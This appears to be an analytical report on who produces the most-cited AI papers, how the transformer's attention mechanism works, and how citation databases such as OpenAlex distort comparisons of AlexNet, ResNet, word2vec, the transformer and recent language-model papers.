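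Papers involving companies also receive about twice as many citations as those without, according to a finding by Klinger and colleagues cited in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). Computing power may contribute to this, but so may companies' choice of what to publish. Ahmed and Wahed note that companies generally publish only when it benefits them, so the work they publish is probably stronger or better publicised than their average project. University researchers have more reason to publish routine results, because their careers depend on publications.

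### The 100 most-cited papers of each year

Stanford HAI measures citation leadership more directly. It uses a program to identify AI papers in OpenAlex from their titles and abstracts, then selects the 100 most-cited papers from each publication year from 2021 to 2024. The lists change as citations accumulate, and the 2024 list is the least settled because its papers have had the least time to collect citations. The lists also depend on OpenAlex's records, which have misplaced the citations of some famous papers.

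Universities produced the most top-100 papers in every year. Companies had 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 but only 6 in 2024. Over the same period, their dominance of model building grew. In 2025, companies released 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI considered notable, and universities released one.

Company involvement in the most-cited papers probably fell less than the drop to six suggests. Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 papers from 2024, as many as Stanford University, and Microsoft had authors on five. The six must therefore leave out some papers with company authors, and Stanford HAI's categories suggest that it counts joint papers by companies and universities separately. The figures are still good evidence that companies working alone produce fewer of the most-cited papers.

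The national figures are clearer:

| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

China's often-quoted rise from 33 to 41 is therefore correct, but nearly all of it came in the last year. The American decline was larger and steadier. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each, so China's count can rise without lowering the American one. Other places also gained, including Australia, which went from 6 papers in 2021 to 14 in 2024.

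Which country leads also depends on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Stanford HAI counts it separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Adding these to China's 41 would give a total between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers have authors in both places. That could put the United States second.

China already leads on broader measures. It accounted for 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and 20.6% of AI citations, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States. These shares are rough because the database lists no country for 39% of that year's publications. The United States remains ahead in notable models, with 50 to China's 30 in 2025. Stanford HAI's web summary, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list.

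### Differences between subfields

Companies' involvement varies greatly across AI, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, published in May 2026. The study divided its conference papers into five groups and measured the rate of "industry collaboration" in each. In research on the web and search engines, the rate stayed between 40% and 60% for most of 2000–2024. It rose quickly in computer vision after 2020 and slightly in language research. In machine learning, it fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024.

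The researchers suggest that companies worked less with universities because they had turned to language models and set up their own research teams. But their method counts any paper with at least one company author, including papers by a company alone. Moving research in-house would not lower this figure unless the companies also stopped publishing at the three machine learning conferences.

Missing data could explain at least part of the fall. The program searched the authors' affiliations recorded in OpenAlex for 171 keywords, such as "inc" and "Google". In the study's list of highly cited papers, the affiliation is blank for the PyTorch paper, which came largely from Facebook, and for Google's BERT paper. If many recent machine learning papers have similar gaps, the program would have missed their company authors. Missing affiliations would also lower the measured rate of international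 collaboration in machine learning, which dropped sharply in the same years, to about 5% on one measure. The researchers attribute that drop to worsening relations between the United States and China.

Other affiliations in the list are wrong or misleading. The list assigns AlexNet to Google because it uses the 2017 reprint, which appeared after the paper's authors had moved. A paper by the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab at a German university appears under Ubiquitous Energy, a company that makes solar windows. Claims about companies' share of AI research should therefore rest on several sources, and the reported decline in that share within machine learning has only one so far.

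The finding that computer vision has the greatest impact is more reliable. The study measures impact by h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a conference's papers have at least *h* citations each. CVPR, the computer vision conference where ResNet appeared, has an h-index of 634. The two older machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, score between 300 and 400, and several conferences in other subfields score around 200.

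The study's list of the five most-cited vision papers omits ResNet, and the transformer paper has 21,210 citations in one part of the study and 6,466 in another. A few errors like these hardly affect an h-index. Conference size is a more serious problem, because a larger conference has more chances to produce highly cited papers, and the study includes 28,934 vision papers but only 7,280 on language.

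Among the most-cited fifth of papers, the average time for a vision paper to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 400 between 2010 and 2019. The researchers suggest that shared benchmarks made new methods quick to reproduce. ResNet and AlexNet are both vision papers, so they came from the area of AI where successful methods spread fastest, regardless of who developed them.

### Computing power, talent or openness

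Some kinds of research seem to require a minimum of computing power, but computing power does not predict well which papers become the most cited. AlexNet needed graphics cards, and the paper predicted that faster ones would improve its results, but these were consumer cards that any rival could have bought. Word2vec succeeded by needing less computation than earlier neural methods, and ResNet beat VGG with fewer operations per image.

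The minimum computing power needed to build a leading language model has since risen steeply. Companies with the most hardware now produce nearly all such models, which is the strongest evidence that computing power matters. If it also determined citations, companies' share of the top 100 papers should have grown along with their share of models. Stanford HAI's figures suggest the opposite, even allowing for the uncertainty about joint papers.

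Talent is harder to separate from computing power because the two move together. When Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton joined Google after AlexNet, they also gained the use of its computers. The best evidence that talent matters separately is that leading universities increased their output of conference papers almost as much as the technology companies did, with far less hardware. Part of that increase came from sharing the companies' machines, and Ahmed and Wahed suggest that the companies wanted trained researchers in return. The Beijing team behind ResNet also had ties to both companies and universities. Shaoqing Ren, one of its four members, was a doctoral student at a Chinese university while working at Microsoft, and the subfield study lists another of his famous papers under the university's name.

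Openness, which helped word2vec and ResNet spread, has the clearest link to citations. The subfield study's lists of highly cited papers include two on free software libraries, PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers. They also include a 2022 paper from a Munich university on the method behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. Companies have become less open as their models have grown. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, and several leading developers no longer disclose how many weights their models have. Some of the companies' most important work never appears in a paper, which would lower their citation counts however much computing power they had.

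A study could test this by comparing models that took similar amounts of computing to train, some with public weights and code and others without. If papers on the open models received far more citations, access would be the better explanation. The comparison would also have to account for the developer's reputation, since a free model from Google attracts more attention than an equally good one from a little-known university.

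## Have transformer and language-model papers overtaken them?

The paper that introduced the transformer now receives more citations a year than AlexNet or word2vec. ResNet still received more than it did in 2023, the latest year with comparable counts. Among papers from the last two years, those on language models are the most cited by a wide margin.

Eight researchers working at Google designed the transformer to translate text. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017), replaced the recurrent networks used in most translation systems with a mechanism called attention.

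### How attention works

A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has to hold everything the network will need from the words so far. Attention lets the network combine information from all the words directly. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and Vaswani's team later kept the attention but removed the recurrence.

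The network multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares one word's query with another word's key to decide how much of the other word's value to use:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> ÷ √d) V

Each row of Q, K and V contains one word's query, key or value, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. QK<sup>T</sup> contains the dot product of every query with every key, which scores how well they match, as in skip-gram. Softmax turns each word's scores into weights, and the output for that word is the weighted average of the values.

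This example uses the word "it" in "the cat drank because it was thirsty", with an assumed query of (2, 1). The table includes only three of the words to keep the example short.

| Word | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
| drank | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| it | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

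The output for "it" is 0.73 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.18 × (1, 1), or about (7.5, 1.1). Most of this output comes from "cat", the word "it" refers to. Training adjusts the three tables so that useful matches like this one get high scores.

Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores small enough for training to work. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random with a spread of 1, their dot products have a spread of √d, which is 8 for keys of 64 numbers. When two scores differ by 8, softmax gives one word about 3,000 times the weight of the other, and small changes to the tables barely change those weights. After the division, the scores differ by 1 and the ratio is about 2.7.

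The original transformer represents each word by 512 numbers. It runs eight of these calculations in parallel, each with its own tables and 64-number vectors, so one can link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its object.

A weighted average is the same in any order, so attention alone could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The network therefore marks each word's position by adding a pattern of numbers to the word's vector. Vaswani and colleagues built the patterns from sine and cosine waves, and found that learned patterns worked almost equally well.

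### Why transformers train faster

A recurrent network processes words one at a time, which leaves much of a graphics card's power unused. An attention layer processes all the words of a training sentence together. This advantage applies mainly to training, because a transformer still writes its output one word at a time.

Vaswani and colleagues also compared how much computation the layers need. For a sentence of *n* words and vectors of *d* numbers, an attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With 50 words and 512 numbers, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million. But attention needs more computation than recurrence for long texts, with about ten times as many operations at 5,000 words.

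The team tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The BLEU scores below measure how closely each system's translations match human ones. GNMT was Google's recurrent translation system, and ConvS2S used convolutions.

| Model | English to German | English to French | Training operations (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
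| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The base model beat GNMT in German with a seventh of the computation, but did worse in French. The big model had the best scores in both languages, using as much computation as GNMT in German and about a sixth as much in French. Training the big model took three and a half days on eight graphics cards and used about twice the computation estimated earlier for the 152-layer ResNet.

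### What BERT and GPT added

The transformer paper trained a separate model for each translation task. OpenAI's first GPT paper, from 2018, trained one transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then trained it a little further on each task. BERT, which Google researchers posted later that year, learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. This suited tasks such as classifying sentences or finding answers in a document. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", showed that a model with 175 billion weights could often do a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training.

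The GPT-3 paper also ranks first among the papers that Asta, an AI research assistant from the research institute Ai2, cites in its answers. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* lists it with 919 citations, followed by the transformer paper. Most of Asta's users are AI researchers, so the ranking mainly reflects the questions they ask.

### Citations per year

No published comparison seems to give yearly citation counts for AlexNet, word2vec, ResNet and the transformer paper from a single database. OpenAlex publishes yearly counts for free, but its record of the transformer paper is badly damaged.

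*Older works referencing newer works* (Srivatsa, 2025) reports that a user of the OpenAlex forum noticed a 2020 paper that appeared to cite one from 2025, "Attention is all you need". The conference that published "Attention is all you need" had not registered an identifier for it, but a Chinese preprint server had registered eight for copies. OpenAlex apparently matched the paper to one of these and used its date. In December 2025, the OpenAlex record had fewer than 7,000 citations, while Google Scholar had more than 200,000.

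The missing citations probably went to the record that carries the title of a paper on tutoring software. If so, OpenAlex data from August 2026 allow a rough comparison. The table shows each paper's citation total divided by the years since it first appeared. The ResNet total comes from the Hugging Face extract.

| Paper | First public | Citations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | December 2012 | 75,716 | 5,500 |
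| word2vec (second paper) | October 2013 | 18,086 | 1,400 |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 224,554 | 21,000 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 77,290 (probable) | 8,400 |

The transformer paper averaged at least 23,500 citations a year in Google Scholar up to December 2025. That average is almost certainly too low, because some of its citations are probably still lost. ResNet's highest count in *Nature*'s analysis, which probably also comes from Google Scholar, works out at about 27,000 a year. AlexNet had 52,025 citations at the end of 2019, according to *The Decade of Deep Learning*, or about 7,400 a year over its first seven years. The transformer paper has come close to ResNet's rate and has gathered citations about three times as fast as AlexNet did at a similar age, though it had a much larger field to cite it.

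Averages do not show whether a paper's citations are rising or falling. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAlex's yearly counts to plot the share of citations that went to the AlexNet and transformer papers. Both shares peaked and then fell.

In a growing field, a paper's share can fall while its citation count holds steady or even rises. The result is believable for AlexNet, which had already dropped out of the top ten in the 2023 references that Van Noorden describes. It is much less certain for the transformer paper, because Lu and colleagues used OpenAlex data from December 2025, the month the forum users found the damaged record. Their curve may therefore include only a small fraction of the paper's citations.

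ResNet's citation rate may have levelled off, because its recent yearly gains in OpenAlex are below its highest count for 2023. This evidence is weak, since that count may come from another database and OpenAlex's rebuild may have distorted the recent figures. Word2vec's citation rate has probably peaked because newer models have replaced fixed word vectors, but the available totals are not enough to confirm it.

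### When transformers took over in language research

Specialists in language processing switched to transformers within about five years. In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of arXiv papers on language from 2013 to 2022. The share of papers using recurrent networks peaked at 43% in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while the share using transformers rose from zero to 47%. The labels are imperfect, and on the related question of whether a paper relied on recurrence, the models' majority answer matched human judgement for 74% of 97 abstracts.

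Researchers who combine linguistics and AI seem to have followed a few years later. *What fifty-one years of Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence research tell us* (Shormani, 2025) analysed 5,750 Web of Science publications from 1974 to March 2024, using a program to search for bursts, periods when citations to a work rise unusually sharply.

| Paper | Burst | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2017 reprint) | 2018–2022 | 16.9 |
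| FastText | 2019–2022 | 19.8 |
| BERT | 2020–2022 | 35.9 |
| ResNet | 2020–2021 | 15.9 |
| Transformer | 2021–2022 | 54.4 |

The transformer paper had the strongest citation burst, about three times as strong as AlexNet's. Judging by the burst dates, transformers took over in 2020 or 2021. BERT's burst started in 2021 according to the study's text, but in 2020 according to its chart. The AlexNet record is for the 2017 reprint, so its burst could hardly have started earlier than it did. Word2vec does not have one of the 12 strongest bursts, although its successor FastText does.

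The sample also extends beyond linguistics. One of its largest groups of works concerns decision methods in which experts rate options with words such as "good" or "poor". The search included these works because researchers call such ratings "linguistic". The dates therefore come from a mixed literature in which few authors build language models.

### The most-cited recent papers

The most-cited paper of the last two years describes DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. The paper had 19,574 citations in OpenAlex in November 2026, according to ResearchBoard. In less than two years, it has passed the second word2vec paper, which had 18,086 citations in what appears to be the same database. It was gaining 38 citations a day, while ResNet gained 54 to 91 a day in 2023.

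Eight of the ten papers on ResearchBoard's list concern AI, and seven of those are about language models, including one that also processes images. The other two papers present cancer statistics and a program for studying evolution. Four of the seven language-model papers are surveys, which review other people's work:

| Place | Paper | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 19,574 |
| 2 | A survey of large language models | 8,747 |
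| 3 | Cancer statistics, 2025 | 7,597 |
| 4 | A survey of false statements by language models | 7,499 |
| 5 | LLaVA-OneVision, a model for text and images | 3,820 |

ResearchBoard dates the survey in second place to 2026, when a journal published it, but it has been available as a preprint since 2023. The survey in fourth place is also from 2023. Both had at least a year longer than DeepSeek-R1 to collect citations, which makes DeepSeek-R1's lead more impressive. ResearchBoard's list also leaves out conference papers, so it would miss a new paper as influential as ResNet if that paper appeared at a conference.

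In *Google Scholar names its most influential papers for 2025*, Austin selected papers from 2024 in the ten leading journals and conferences in Google Scholar's ranking and counted their citations up to July 2025. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins interact with other molecules, came first with 5,961. MiniGPT-4, a free model that answers questions about pictures, was second with 3,356. A paper on improving LLaVA, another model for text and images, was third with 2,998. A paper on a discovery tool for biologists can therefore still be cited more than papers on language models, at least among papers in these ten publications.

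### Models without papers

Doctoral students in Saudi Arabia built MiniGPT-4 to imitate some abilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. Their paper could appear on Austin's list because a leading conference accepted it. OpenAI posted its report on GPT-4 online in 2023 without submitting it to a journal or conference. Many researchers rebuilt AlexNet from its paper, but they could only test GPT-4, because the report left out the model's size and most details of its training.

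Some important systems have no such report. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 with an announcement on its website. Leading companies now describe many new models in announcements and system cards, which set out a model's abilities, risks and test results. A researcher who uses such a model may cite the web page or an older paper by the same company, or may only name the product. A link to a product page usually adds nothing to any paper's citation count.

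Researchers often mention large language models, GPT and ChatGPT. *From inference to prediction* found that, among the techniques named in scientific papers, mentions of these three have grown fastest since 2022, while those of convolutional networks have levelled off. It also notes that scientists who use these products control only the prompt, not the training data, weights or updates.

Even when companies publish reports on their language models, the citations are divided among many reports. A company may release several models a year, each with its own report, while people who used a residual network in 2018 and in 2024 could cite the same ResNet paper. A family of models can therefore be very widely used without any one report reaching ResNet's citation total.

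The most-cited recent papers fit this explanation. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the model. None of the ten papers on ResearchBoard's list presents a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although these companies make the strongest public models. Recent citation counts are therefore better evidence of which open models researchers build on than of which models are most capable or most used. It is unknown how many citations the closed models lose this way.

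### One shift or two?

The transformer extended the change in methods that AlexNet began, but it also moved the centre of the field from images to language. AlexNet helped replace hand-designed features with features that a network learned. According to Ustyuzhanin and colleagues, the share of computer vision papers on arXiv that used hand-built features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share that used deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. The transformer replaced one kind of feature-learning network with another, which researchers still trained by gradient descent on graphics cards.

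Vaswani's team made an existing idea much more general, and most of the original transformer's parts were also familiar. It uses ReLUs, dropout, the Adam training method, learned word embeddings and residual connections. As the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, the residual connections keep the training signal from vanishing, as gates do in a recurrent network. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that most of the works in the transformer paper's reference list cite the LSTM paper and the 2014 attention paper.

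The design then spread to vision. Swin Transformer, a 2021 image-recognition network from the Microsoft laboratory that had produced ResNet, is among the most-cited vision papers in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, with 8,666 citations. Vision and language researchers mostly used different kinds of network before 2017, but many now use the same kind.

Citations might be expected to show whether a paper displaced its predecessors. The disruption index tries to measure this:

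(a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high value suggests that the paper made earlier work unnecessary. If *a* is 300, *b* is 200 and *c* is 9,500, the index is only 0.01, because so many papers cite the earlier work for other reasons.

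Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that three versions of the index, including one that leaves out *c*, stayed near zero throughout the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. The 2014 attention paper scored 0.10 and BERT scored −0.06. The researchers could not score the transformer paper because of the state of the OpenAlex records. The index did not reflect a change that is obvious in the abstracts, so its low values are poor evidence that the transformer merely continued earlier work.

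Lu and colleagues present the best case that the transformer was a larger break than AlexNet. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each of 7.2 million computer science abstracts and measured how unequally the papers were spread across those keywords, with 0 meaning perfectly evenly. This inequality stayed level through AlexNet's victory in 2012, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years from 2017. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55% over the same period.

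The timing weakens this argument. Vaswani's team posted the paper in June 2017, too late to influence many of that year's publications, and the researchers smoothed their curves over three years, which blurs the date of any change. Klinger's team also found that the diversity of AI topics stopped rising in 2017. Something probably changed around then, but the deep-learning boom that AlexNet started was already five years old and could have caused the same narrowing without the transformer.
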